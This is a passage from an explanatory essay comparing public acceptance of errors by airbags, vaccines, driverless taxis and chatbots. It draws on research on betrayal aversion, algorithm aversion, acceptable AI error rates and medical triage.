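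Many poorer countries kept the oral vaccine longer because it is cheap, needs no needle and is better at stopping the virus from spreading. Where polio still circulated, these advantages prevented more cases of paralysis than the vaccine caused. In the United States, the relevant alternative was a safer vaccine rather than no vaccine, just as the relevant alternative to Takata's inflators was a safer airbag rather than no airbag.

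### Finding the harm and paying for it

RotaShield's problem came to light through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which doctors, manufacturers and parents can report any illness that follows a vaccination. In trials before licensing, five of 10,054 infants who received one of several rotavirus vaccines developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* counts 15 reports of the condition to VAERS between September 1998 and early July 1999. That July, CDC asked doctors to stop giving the vaccine while it investigated.

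Reports alone can't prove that a vaccine is to blame, because between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 American infants developed intussusception even without one. If those cases were spread evenly over the first year of life, a million infants would have about 15 of them in any two weeks. CDC therefore ran two large studies to compare the rate in vaccinated infants with the expected rate, and found a pattern that coincidence would not produce. In the two weeks after a first dose, the risk was 20 to 30 times as high as normal. After a second dose it was 3 to 7 times as high, and after a third it was no higher than normal.

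Lists of chatbot errors, such as Charlotin's record of invented court cases, are still at the first of these two stages, because nobody has compared the people who used a chatbot with similar people who didn't. NHTSA had a simpler task with airbags, because a skull fracture and a mark on the bag's cover can show what killed someone.

Congress set up a compensation scheme for people injured by vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine had driven several makers out of the market. Families don't have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear, and if a case fits, the scheme presumes that the vaccine was the cause. The table includes intussusception within 21 days of a rotavirus dose. Other claimants have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury, which can take years. The money for awards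 comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, and in return the law protects makers from most lawsuits.

The case for such a scheme is that a vaccinated child also protects other people, so those who benefit should share the cost when a child is hurt. Not every scheme is generous. Britain pays a single sum of £120,000, and only for severe disability. The separate American programme for Covid vaccines has compensated only a small fraction of its thousands of applicants.

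People injured by airbags have usually had to sue. Takata's bankruptcy left a trust fund for its victims, and the fund expects well over 100 more claims in the next five years, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*. In December 2026, the fund's trustee urged American states not to renew a car's registration until its Takata inflator is replaced.

### What acceptance rested on, and who paid

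By the time people accepted airbags and the later rotavirus vaccines, officials could state roughly how many people each product saved and how many it harmed. Officials had also visibly changed each product, or the way people used it, after the first deaths or injuries. Regulators could force a dangerous version off the market, and the injured had some way to claim money. Chatbot companies do well on only one of these points, since they can replace a faulty model within a day, while Takata's airbag recall has lasted more than ten years. They have no agreed figure for the good or the harm their products do.

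Some people remained unpersuaded by the measurements. After a 1998 paper wrongly linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, the share of young children in England who had the vaccine fell from above 90% to about 80%, although large studies found no such link. General Motors offered airbags to Americans in the mid-1970s, but fitted them to no more than about 10,000 cars and gave up, citing a lack of interest. Airbags became universal because a 1991 law required them, so some of the apparent acceptance was compliance. From 1998, owners who worried about the bags could apply for an off switch.

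The ratio of lives saved to deaths also means little to the families of those who died. Most of the children killed by airbags would have survived their crashes without one, and most of the people saved were adults in other cars. Likewise, an infant who developed a blocked bowel after RotaShield might never have caught a serious rotavirus infection. Experiments on betrayal suggest that people also mind a death more when a safety device causes it. NHTSA could defend airbags as a whole by pointing to the thousands of people they had saved, but only riding in the back seat and gentler airbags reduced the danger to the children at risk.

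## How people judge errors made by machines

Suppose 10,000 people have a serious crash in each of two car models. In the first model, 200 die from the impact. In the second, 100 die from the impact and one more dies because the airbag opens with too much force. Most people given this choice in an experiment preferred the first car, although it roughly doubled their risk of death.

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff reported this result in 2003 and called it *betrayal aversion*, an extra dislike of a harm caused by the thing meant to protect against it. They stated the risks as 2% for the first car and 1% plus 0.01% for the second. More than two-thirds of the participants chose the first car, though the second was safer. People who saw plain risks of 2% and 1.01%, with no mention of a deadly airbag, picked 1.01%, so confusion about the numbers doesn't explain the choice. Koehler and Gershoff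 also ran versions with vaccines and smoke alarms. In the smoke-alarm version, described in The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011), the newer alarm halved the risk of dying in a fire but had wiring that sometimes started one.

In *Safety First?*, Gershoff and Koehler (2011) ran five more experiments to find out how much of this reaction is emotional. The aversion was weaker when the airbag might fail to open than when it might open and kill, although the extra risk was one in 10,000 in both cases. Positive imagery and graphs of the two risks also weakened it. People choosing for somebody else took the safer car more often than people choosing for themselves. In the fifth experiment, people who scored high on a test of intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer option, according to *Time*.

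### Whether betrayal aversion is a mistake

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in 2005 that people follow a rule of thumb that says to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. In his view, the rule works well when applied to a security guard who robs the shop he is paid to protect. It works badly when applied to an airbag, which a buyer should judge by whether it lowers the total risk of death.

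Koehler and Gershoff replied that a death caused by an airbag causes harm beyond the death itself. It can leave the victim's family and friends with a lasting mistrust of carmakers and safety agencies, and make the world seem less safe. They argued that a driver might reasonably accept some extra risk to avoid these harms, and they still defended accepting "a small increased risk of death" in a 2011 passage that The Skeptical OB quotes.

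Sunstein answered that the argument works only if drivers are so altruistic that they would risk their own lives to spare other people distress. He also called it circular, since people feel that distress only because they are averse to betrayal.

The circularity is less damaging than it seems, since distress is real whatever causes it. The size of the trade-off is a bigger problem for Koehler and Gershoff. In the example of 10,000 crashes, choosing the first car prevents one death by airbag but adds 100 deaths by impact. To justify that choice, the mistrust that follows one airbag death would have to be about as bad as a hundred deaths. But real buyers, unlike the participants, can't take the percentages as given. If a device has killed someone, its maker's other safety figures may also be wrong. Takata, for example, misled regulators about its inflators for years. Outside the laboratory,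 some of what looks like betrayal aversion may therefore be sensible doubt about the stated 1% risk.

Sunstein also predicted that people would show much the same aversion when buying safety devices for friends or relatives, but participants in the 2011 experiments showed less of it when they chose for others. This suggests that the aversion comes more from the chooser's own dread than from a moral rule, which ought to apply to everyone.

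A machine has no intentions, so it isn't obvious that it can betray anyone. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) studied betrayal between people, using real money. Players in six countries chose between a sure 10 points and a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. On average, they demanded better odds when another player would decide the outcome than when a random draw would, although the payoffs were the same. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) measured the same preference in each of 56 students. About 45% were averse to betrayal, 32% preferred relying on a person to relying on chance, and the rest treated the two alike.

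Someone who sees a chatbot's error as bad luck, like an unlucky draw, will probably mind it less than a person's deceit. But people who relied on the chatbot as an expert may feel let down, as they did by the airbag. Companies probably make this reaction more common when they advertise expert advice.

### After people see a machine err

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon a machine's advice after seeing it err, even when it errs less than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In one of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students had done, based on the students' applications. They could rely on a statistical model or on human judgement, and earned a bonus for accurate forecasts. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though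 it beat the human forecasters.

In a later study, the same researchers found that many more people were willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites a review that similarly concluded that people trust an algorithm less when they feel less control over its decisions. Chatbot users have much more control than passengers in a driverless car, because they can rephrase the question or edit the answer.

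Other experiments found the opposite preference. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then showed them advice. Participants relied more on the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. People may start with high expectations of a machine and then react strongly when it gets something wrong.

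Whether people prefer AI or a person also depends on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combined 163 studies. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't call for individual treatment, as in detecting fraud. They preferred people when either condition failed, as it often does in therapy and medical diagnosis. A general dislike of machines therefore can't explain the results.

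If algorithm aversion depends on seeing errors, it will do little to protect chatbot users from errors that look plausible. Someone who catches a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word may stop trusting it with arithmetic but still trust it about pensions, where its mistakes are more costly and harder to see.

### The error rates that people say they accept

A Copenhagen hospital introduced a program that diagnosed osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, and it misclassified the first patient. The team had spent almost a year preparing and was surprised at how sceptical it became. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the survey that followed, in which 44 members of the radiology department said how often people and AI "may" make mistakes on such X-rays. Their average answers were 11.3% for people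 and 6.8% for AI.

In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knee X-rays, and the program disagreed with experts on 13%. The staff therefore accepted roughly the error rate that people already had, but wanted the program's error rate to fall by about half.

The poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. The researchers also excluded as an outlier one participant who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that participant would shrink the gap between the two averages from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

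Patients often express the same double standard. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer. They thought mistakes were human and saw little point in introducing a technology that also made them. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 survey at a breast clinic, 66% of patients preferred a radiologist to read their mammogram even if AI were more accurate, but 61% were willing to have both read it.

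*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* made by AI, a 2026 study of people with an eye disease, asked patients to rank combinations of features, such as the error rate, the speed of the result and whether anyone checked it. Patients cared far more about the error rate and whether the result was checked than about whether a person or AI made the decision. They also hardly cared whether the checker was a person or AI. Yet several wrote in their comments that AI should not be used at all.

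The comments and the rankings probably differ because only the ranking required patients to give up some accuracy to get a human. Eye patients may also be more relaxed about AI than breast patients, so a ranking study in a breast clinic would be a better test.

One good reason to demand a lower error rate from a machine is that, as two of the Swedish women pointed out, a fault in an AI system could repeat itself on a large scale, whereas one radiologist's bad day affects few patients. Suppose two radiologists each miss 5% of cancers, and their mistakes are independent. If both read every image, only 0.25% of cancers will get past both of them. Two copies of the same program would miss the same 5%, because they make the same characteristic errors.

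### How safe people say a driverless car must be

Researchers can compare what people say they will tolerate from driverless cars with what they tolerate in practice. Shariff and colleagues analysed answers from 1,745 Americans about how much safer than the average driver a driverless ride-hailing service would have to be before they would use it. Only 11% said they would ride in a car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have.

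Much of this caution extended to human drivers. Half the respondents answered the same question about a human driver, and at 10% or 50% safer than average, they were not significantly more willing to ride than those asked about a self-driving car. They were clearly more willing only at 75% and 90%. The median respondent also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes that would see a car only 10% safer than average as less safe than their own driving. The scale didn't let people rate themselves as worse than average, so the researchers repeated the survey with one that did. People who thought well of their own driving still wanted the car to be safer than others did.

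In four studies in China and South Korea, Liu, Wang and Vincent found that people wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Researchers can estimate such figures without asking anyone to invent a number. In an earlier survey of 499 people, reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) presented some people with different levels of risk for self-driving vehicles and others with levels for human-driven ones, and recorded how many accepted each. They could then compare the levels of risk that the same share of people accepted. However, this method still measures what people say about a car they may never have seen.

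### Whether to wait for a safer car

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued against waiting until driverless cars were nearly perfect to release them. They estimated that releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, rather than 75% or 90% safer, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and driving on real roads would help developers improve them faster.

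A simplified example shows how releasing driverless cars early could save more lives than waiting for safer ones. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and driverless cars could replace every human driver at once. Cars that are 10% safer would save 4,000 lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years either way, waiting for them would mean 40,000 more deaths.

The example leaves out the public's reaction. The better cars would save 36,000 lives a year, so if a few shocking crashes led governments to delay them by little more than a year, that delay would cancel the whole gain from early release. Betrayal aversion therefore matters to the calculation even if it is irrational.

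Another reason to wait is that safety estimates are uncertain. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* that driverless cars should be perhaps ten times as safe as the average person before release, because simulations leave out strange events on real roads. A car that seems 10% safer than a person in tests could easily turn out to be more dangerous, but if it seems ten times as safe, the estimate could be five times too high and the car would still be an improvement.

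### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculated that they had 80% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 91% fewer causing serious injury or death.

Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police records for the same cities, adjusted for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. They also account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about a third of all injury crashes. Including these crashes raises the estimated human rate, but without them the 80% reduction would still be about 70%.

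Critics also object that Waymo analyses its own record, although the crash reports are public. They point out that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober person in a new car must be smaller. They also argue that 127 million miles is too few to learn much about deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet no safer than average would average about 1.5 deaths over that distance, with roughly a one-in-five chance of none.

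To compare Waymo's record with what people demand, the percentages need converting. A car that avoids a share $r$ of crashes is $1/(1-r)$ times as safe:

| Standard or result | Crashes avoided | Times as safe as the average driver |
|---|---|---|
| Early release, in the RAND argument | 10% | 1.1 |
| Median American's view of their own driving | 66% | 2.9 |
| Demand in China and South Korea | 75–80% | 4–5 |
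| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 80% | 5 |
| Koopman's suggestion | 90% | 10 |
| Waymo, crashes with serious injury or death | 91% | 11 |

The rows don't all count the same kind of crash, but by its own figures Waymo has roughly reached the level of safety that people say they want. Even so, UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a national survey in which more than 60% said they would probably or definitely avoid a driverless car. About 85% expected such cars to destroy jobs in ride-hailing and delivery, which making the cars safer would not prevent.

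Meanwhile, Waymo provided about 14 million trips in 2025, which shows that a technology can grow quickly while most people say they would avoid it. The survey answers may still have been sincere, because the riders chose to ride and live in the few cities where they can. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, expects people to stop treating deaths caused by computers so differently as they gain experience.

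### What turns people against driverless cars

In October 2023, California suspended the driverless-car permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after a crash that a human driver started. On 2 October, the driver hit a woman in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. The state said the cars were unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because it had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

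Waymo went on operating in the same city, so the authorities hadn't lost patience with driverless cars in general. As with Takata, much of the punishment was for concealment. The error also looked inhuman, because few people would drive off with somebody under the car, and a court would treat it as a crime if they did.

Machine failures can attract attention even when nobody dies. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco power substation knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars correctly treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stalled cars blocked junctions. A city supervisor called for a hearing. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* contrasts this reaction with the public's indifference to ordinary road deaths, which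 average more than 100 a day in the United States.

The contrast is fair, but it leaves out that the cars failed together. One car hesitating at a dark junction is a nuisance, but a whole fleet hesitating at the same moment can block an ambulance. Human drivers hardly ever all make the same mistake at once. Waymo's average crash rate, like KataGo's average win rate, is a poor guide to a rare situation that affects every copy of the program. In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

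In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that people also blame autonomous machines more than human beings for identical harm, and their own study found a similar bias in language models. This could affect compensation as well as opinion. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) list betrayal aversion among the biases against driverless cars, alongside a preference for what is natural or normal.

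### Distrusting chatbots and using them anyway

People show the same gap between opinion and behaviour with chatbots, on a much larger scale. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% must have been using AI without being willing to trust it.

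This can be consistent, because trust in general is different from trust for a particular task. Most people wouldn't need to trust a chatbot much to let it suggest a birthday message, since a bad suggestion does almost no harm. Some users can check the result, as a programmer does by running the code. Others have no good alternative. A person with a rash on a Sunday night may otherwise have to worry for three days before seeing a doctor.

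Another explanation is that people express distrust in surveys but don't act on it. In the Melbourne survey, two-thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. Checking takes up time that people often use chatbots to save.

High use doesn't prove that the public has accepted chatbot errors. People kept buying cars with Takata's defective airbag inflators because they didn't know which cars had them. Low trust ratings don't mean that people will give chatbots up, either. Better evidence of acceptance would be people continuing to use a chatbot for a task after learning how often it gets that task wrong.

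### Where the comparison with airbags fails

Defenders of chatbots sometimes argue that people should tolerate their errors as they tolerate those of airbags, because the benefits are so much larger. The argument needs several facts that are available for airbags, and mostly for Waymo's cars, but not for chatbots in general:

| | Airbags | Waymo's taxis | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured benefit | Estimates of lives saved | Injuries avoided per mile | Time saved on some tasks, but no overall figure in lives or money |
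| Known error rate | Investigators counted the deaths | Public crash reports | Varies widely between tests, with no figure for ordinary use |
| Human baseline | The same crash without an airbag | Human drivers in the same cities | Only a few tasks |
| Detectable error | Yes, after the crash | Yes, after the crash | Often not |
| Informed choice | Warning labels, and a back seat | Riders choose, but pedestrians don't | A general warning, and search summaries that nobody asked for |
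| Redress | Lawsuits and recalls | Lawsuits, recalls and loss of permits | A few court cases with mixed results |

No figure exists for the benefits of chatbots, and research alone could not produce one that can be compared directly with the harms. Airbags save lives and occasionally kill people, so NHTSA could subtract the deaths from the lives saved. A chatbot may save a million people ten minutes each and give one person advice that ruins their health, and weighing these against each other requires deciding how much each matters. As with airbags, the people who benefit also tend not to be the people who are harmed.

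There is often no human performance to compare a chatbot's with, because nobody did the same work before. Many people who now ask a chatbot about a contract would never have paid a lawyer. They might have searched the web, called a relative or done nothing. Chatbots did about as well as web searches on politics, but that may not hold for contracts.

Courts have only begun to decide who is liable for AI errors. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on fares for bereaved relatives. In 2025, an American court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over an accusation that ChatGPT had made up about him, partly because the company warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong. Such a warning doesn't identify which answers are likely to contain errors. NHTSA's labels were more useful because they identified which seat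 was dangerous for which child. In the European Union, a revised liability law that covers software applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it deals mainly with injury and damage, not financial losses from bad advice.

### Medical triage as a closer match

*Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The airbag comparison could work for triage because the benefit and the harm are of the same kind: a system can catch an emergency or miss one. Nurses on telephone lines already do this job, so a system can be compared with a human baseline.

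Suppose a nurse line handles 1,000 emergencies and misses 50 of them, while a chatbot misses 30 of the same 1,000 (the numbers are invented). The chatbot catches 25 that the nurse line missed and misses 5 that the nurse line caught, so it helps five patients for each one it harms. That is about the ratio of lives saved to deaths caused for passenger airbags in 1996. The families of the five patients it harmed would have good reason to feel betrayed. But a health service with both sets of decisions could find out what the five cases had in common and change the system, as carmakers did with airbags.

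The error rate that matters is the one for patient and chatbot together, which tests of the chatbot alone don't measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of symptoms and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. On their own, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and the right kind of care in 56%. People who used the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and the right kind of care in fewer than 45%. They did no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

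Results are more encouraging when a clinician uses the system. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied almost 40,000 visits in which some clinicians had a language model that warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the study didn't show a significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. But it measured the benefit in real clinics, against clinicians working without the model, which few studies of chatbots have done.

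People harmed by a machine's errors would still need a way to get redress. *Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2021 survey of women at a breast-screening programme, in which about 52% thought that software developers and radiologists should share responsibility for an AI system's mistakes. Shared responsibility can leave an injured patient with two parties who blame each other, which is one reason compensation funds like the one for vaccines don't require proof of fault.

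A health service could also use both the nurse and the chatbot, and send a patient to hospital if either was worried. In the example, this arrangement would miss 25 emergencies, compared with 50 for the nurse alone and 30 for the chatbot alone, but it would lead to more unnecessary trips to hospital. The patients with macular disease might well accept it, since they wanted a second check and hardly minded whether a person or a machine did it.
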